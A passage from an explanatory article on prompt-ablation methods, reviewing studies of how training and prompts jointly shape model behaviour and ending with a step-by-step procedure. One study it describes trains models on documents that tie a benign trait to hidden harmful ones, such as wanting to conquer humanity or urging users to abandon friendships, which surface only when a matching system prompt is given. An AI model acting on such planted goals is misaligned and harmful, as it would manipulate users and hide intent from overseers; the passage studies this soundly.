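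They did this separately for three characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who is interested in quantum computing and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and talks people out of their friendships.

For each character, the researchers wrote three system prompts that asked for one trait and did not mention the other. One of Quanquer's was "You are deeply fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing." They then asked questions about the unmentioned trait, such as what the model's ultimate goal was. They collected 100 replies per prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each reply showed the trait:

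| Unmentioned trait | Neither documents nor prompt | Prompt only | Documents only | Documents and prompt | Range across the three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers acacia trees | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 45% to 73% |
| Wants to conquer humanity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.0% | 21% to 62% |
| Urges the user to give up a friendship | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44.7% | 37% to 59% |

The conquest goal appears only when the model has been trained on the documents and is also given the system prompt. Its rate is 47% in that condition and 0% in the other three, so the interaction is (47 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 47 percentage points. An experimenter who varied only the prompt, using the model trained on the documents, would see the rate rise from 0% to 47% and wrongly attribute the goal to the prompt alone. One who compared the two models only without a system prompt would find 0% in both and wrongly conclude that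 the documents had no effect.

In 300 attempts with Ducky's system prompts, the model without the documents never gave a reply that turned users away from their friends. This also helps to rule out the prompts' description of a "companion" as the cause of such replies. If the 300 replies were independent, the true rate of such replies is probably below about 1%. But they came from only ten questions, and other questions could give a different result.

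Hahm and colleagues do not report testing the Acaciawl model with a prompt about another animal, so it is unclear whether the acacia trees depended on owls or would have appeared with any favourite animal. They did run this control in a parallel experiment that used further fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Fine-tuning on the trait in the documents brought out the other trait in 49% to 93% of replies, compared with 0% to 10% after fine-tuning on a similar trait that was not in the documents.

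Some of that selectivity may come from how the researchers made the documents. Their description of Acaciawl included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ordinary text rarely links two traits so explicitly. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often such links form in commercial models, although the experiment shows that they can form.

The Hitler experiment used similar logic when it gave the same assistant-like examples to versions of GPT-4.1 with different amounts of fine-tuning. For the closing question, an experimenter could compare two checkpoints of an open model, saved before and after one stage of chat training. Comparing two commercial models is less informative because they usually differ in size, data and several stages of training, so a difference in their behaviour doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

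### Labels that contradict their meaning

Flipping the labels on examples is an older way to set them against a strong prior. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models examples with reversed labels, such as favourable film reviews marked "negative". They used six two-label datasets and put 16 examples per label in every prompt. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%.

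The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was reversed. PaLM, a Google base model, fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 models dropped to about chance but not clearly below it, and small models generally changed little. The researchers concluded that only large models can override the meaning of the labels.

All of these prompts contained examples, so the drop from 90.3% to 22.5% reflects the difference between correct and reversed examples. Measuring how far the reversed examples moved the model from its default would require a prompt with no examples.

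An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret than one near 20%. The examples may have weakened the prior without establishing the new rule, or the model may have followed the reversal on some datasets and ignored it on others. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models' predictions matched the reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of film reviews.

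The same paper cites a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero as further evidence that small models can't learn the reversal. But this rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one. No prediction can match both when every label is reversed, so even a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero.

Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version further trained on instructions. When they replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter versions. However, Flan-PaLM never scored clearly below chance, even when every label was reversed. Instruction training had apparently made the model better at learning what arbitrary labels stand for, but less likely to use a familiar word against its meaning.

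This doesn't hold for every instruction-trained model, since text-davinci-002 followed the reversed labels well. The researchers did not compare it with GPT-3 in this way because they couldn't tell whether instruction training was the only difference between them.

Symbol tuning, another kind of training, restored some of the lost ability. Developers train a model on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so it has to infer each label's meaning from the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that symbol-tuned models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models of every size tested. On some datasets they did much better than guessing, although their training had included no reversed labels.

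Training therefore also shapes how much weight a model gives to examples. If one model drops the closing question after the wax example and another keeps it, the second may have a stronger habit, or it may have learned to give examples less weight.

### Redefining the minus sign

Treating a minus sign as subtraction should be one of a language model's strongest habits. Chang, Kaya and Chang (2025), in *Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory*, gave four models two false equations, 2 − 3 = 5 and 7 − 4 = 11, and then asked for 15 − 8. The models treated the sign as addition and answered 23.

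The paper describes this as 100% reinterpretation but doesn't give the number of trials. If GPT-4o, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek answered once each, the result is four out of four. Even if we treat the models as interchangeable, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 40% to 100%.

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, reports a similar test with different sums and older models. After two examples, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched to addition, while GPT-3.5 Turbo kept subtracting. The paper prints one answer per model. It also gives the following success rates for redefined operators with different numbers of examples:

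| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 12% | 45% | 48% | 52% |
| Two | 35% | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Four | 72% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Eight | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If these figures are reliable, a single example overrode a very strong default about half the time in three of the models. But the paper gives no sample size for them either, and the 2025 paper it refers to as the authoritative report used different sums and models in its subtraction test.

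One example also leaves the new rule uncertain, because 7 − 4 = 11 fits "subtract, then add 8" as well as it fits addition. Some failures after one example may therefore occur because the model applies the wrong new rule rather than the old one.

Chang included a control that other ablations could use. It replaces the minus sign with ⊙, a symbol with no standard arithmetic meaning, and keeps the numbers the same. All the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave the sum. GPT-3.5 Turbo could evidently infer addition from two examples, so the familiar meaning of the minus sign probably caused its failure in the original test. This evidence is weak, though, because at the 35% success rate in the table, GPT-3.5 Turbo would fail a single trial about two times in three.

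A closing question has no equivalent of ⊙, but the experimenter can compare it with another feature of the reply for which the model has no strong preference. Suppose the model writes quantities as words in half of its replies and as figures in the other half. If one example raises the share with words to 80%, examples clearly influence this model. If an equally clear example then doesn't change how often the model ends with a question, the closing question probably has a strong prior. The comparison is only approximate, because one example may show some features more clearly than others.

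Another problem is that examples can fit more than one rule. Chang and colleagues gave the examples 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20, which fit both addition and "subtract, then multiply by ten". Asked for 15 − 8, DeepSeek and Gemini answered 23, while Claude and GPT-4o answered 70. Claude and GPT-4o seemed to use the same rule, but when asked for 57 − 81, Claude answered 240 and GPT-4o answered −240. An ablation needs test requests on which the possible rules give different results, or researchers can mistake one rule for another.

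Models learn both addition and subtraction in training, so the examples only have to change which operation the sign stands for. Even a reliable version of this experiment would therefore not show that the prompt overrides training.

### A strong prior or a missing ability

A model may also fail to follow examples because it can't do what they show. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tested this with images that contradict what models usually see. When asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock, models often answer two. The researchers compared such images with ordinary ones, where the usual answer is also correct.

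With 16 examples in the prompt, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 percentage points in accuracy on the unusual images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unusual images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of image.

Some of this contrast is a ceiling effect. Without examples, the 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged which way an object was facing in 93.3% of the ordinary images, so it could gain at most 6.7 points. But a ceiling can't explain the counting results, where both models gained about 30 points on animals with an unusual number of legs and lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals. The examples probably made the models rely less on their knowledge of the species, which helps with a three-legged peacock but can hurt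 with a normal one.

The researchers also estimated the prior by replacing each image with a caption that identified the object, such as "A girl carrying an umbrella", and asking which way the object faced. The 32-billion-parameter model chose the right one of six directions for 42.1% of the ordinary images and 2.7% of the unusual ones. Guessing would give 16.7%, so the model favoured the usual directions even without the image.

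In another test, they blocked the parts of the image that the network represented as the familiar object. This raised Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8% without any examples. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts was less effective on all five tasks in both models tested. This is good evidence that the familiar object contributed to the errors.

Examples did not reliably help when models were weak at counting. The researchers asked models to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, so that expectations about animals could not influence the answers. Examples improved accuracy for some numbers of shapes and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

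These gains come from prompts with 16 examples, so they don't show what one example would do.

### A task's story and an assigned persona

An ablation can also miss the cause of a behaviour if the experimenter removes the wrong part of the prompt. Developers often describe a character in the system prompt and expect it to determine how an agent acts. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) compares the effect of such a persona with that of the story around the task.

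The researchers built three investigation games, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault in a company and a diamond theft. All three had the same stages and types of action. At each turn, the agent could read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move. The researchers combined the games with ten personas and three models (Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B), for 1,890 sessions in total. Each persona had the same description in every game.

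The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. With all three models, agents read most in the computer game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the theft game. The persona explained slightly more than the story only for how often Llama moved.

These ratios depend on which stories and personas the researchers chose. The stories came from very different fields, while the personas described learning styles and, by design, contained no direct orders. Within the disease game alone, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona.

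The games also differed slightly in how many documents (12 to 15) and characters (5 to 7) they had. An agent that chose at random would read more in a game with more documents, so these differences may explain a small part of the story effect.

The story is part of the prompt, but it contains no instruction to read more or talk more. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to associations in the training text, where medicine often appears with consultation and computing with documentation. The agents seem unlikely to have been choosing the best strategy in two of the games, because more talking in the disease game and more testing in the theft game went with lower success in two of the three models. They might have been doing so in the computer game, where more reading went with higher success.

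This looks like the pattern in Behavioral Couplings, where the prompt triggers a tendency learned in training. The evidence that the tendency comes from training is weaker here because the study did not include a model without the associations.

The researchers also rewrote a persona that had behaved consistently across the games, removing words that pointed to particular actions but keeping the psychological description. Its consistency across the stories fell by 95%. The measure is based on correlations between the persona's behaviour in different games, so this doesn't mean that 95% of its actions changed. The drop suggests that a phrase such as "prefers learning through conversation" affects an agent more reliably than an abstract trait does. Removing the whole persona would not have shown which words mattered.

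### A decision procedure

The following steps put these tests in an order that avoids the most common mistakes.

1. **Measure the default.** Define the behaviour, leave the system turn empty and test many kinds of request. If the rate is close to 0% or 100%, look for requests that bring it nearer the middle, because otherwise a large shift in log-odds could go unnoticed.

2. **Remove every suspected part of the prompt at once.** If the habit disappears, continue with step 3. If it persists, go to step 4. If it only becomes less common, do both.

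3. **Find out which parts matter.** Add the parts to the bare prompt one at a time and then in pairs. A part that restores the habit alone is sufficient for it in this model. Then remove each part from the full prompt to see which ones are necessary. Continue with step 7.

4. **Look for cues in the request.** Change its topic, wording and format. If the habit appears only with some versions, a cue in the request is probably triggering it. If it appears with nearly all of them, a strong prior becomes more likely.

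5. **Add one opposite example.** Compare it with a neutral example and with a matched one that shows the habit, using several versions of each. If one example has little effect, try two, four, eight and 16. A habit that yields to one example has a weak prior relative to that example, whatever its origin.

6. **Find out why examples fail.** If even many examples have little effect, tell the model directly to drop the habit. If the instruction fails too, the model may lack the ability to do what you ask. If the instruction works, test whether similar examples can change a feature on which the model has no strong preference. A large change there points to a strong prior for the original habit, while little change suggests that examples have little influence on this model.

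7. **Run the main prompts on a second version of the model.** The two versions should differ in one stage of training. If the habit's rate differs between them by the same amount with every prompt, that stage of training affects the habit regardless of the prompt. If a part of the prompt has the same effect in both, its effect does not depend on that stage. If the part works in only one version, the habit depends on both the prompt and the training.

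8. **Limit the conclusion to the comparison.** For example, "In this model, removing the companion line reduces closing questions from 80% to 10%" is a claim that a prompt ablation can support. If no suitable second version exists, report how the habit responds to the prompt and leave its origin in training open.
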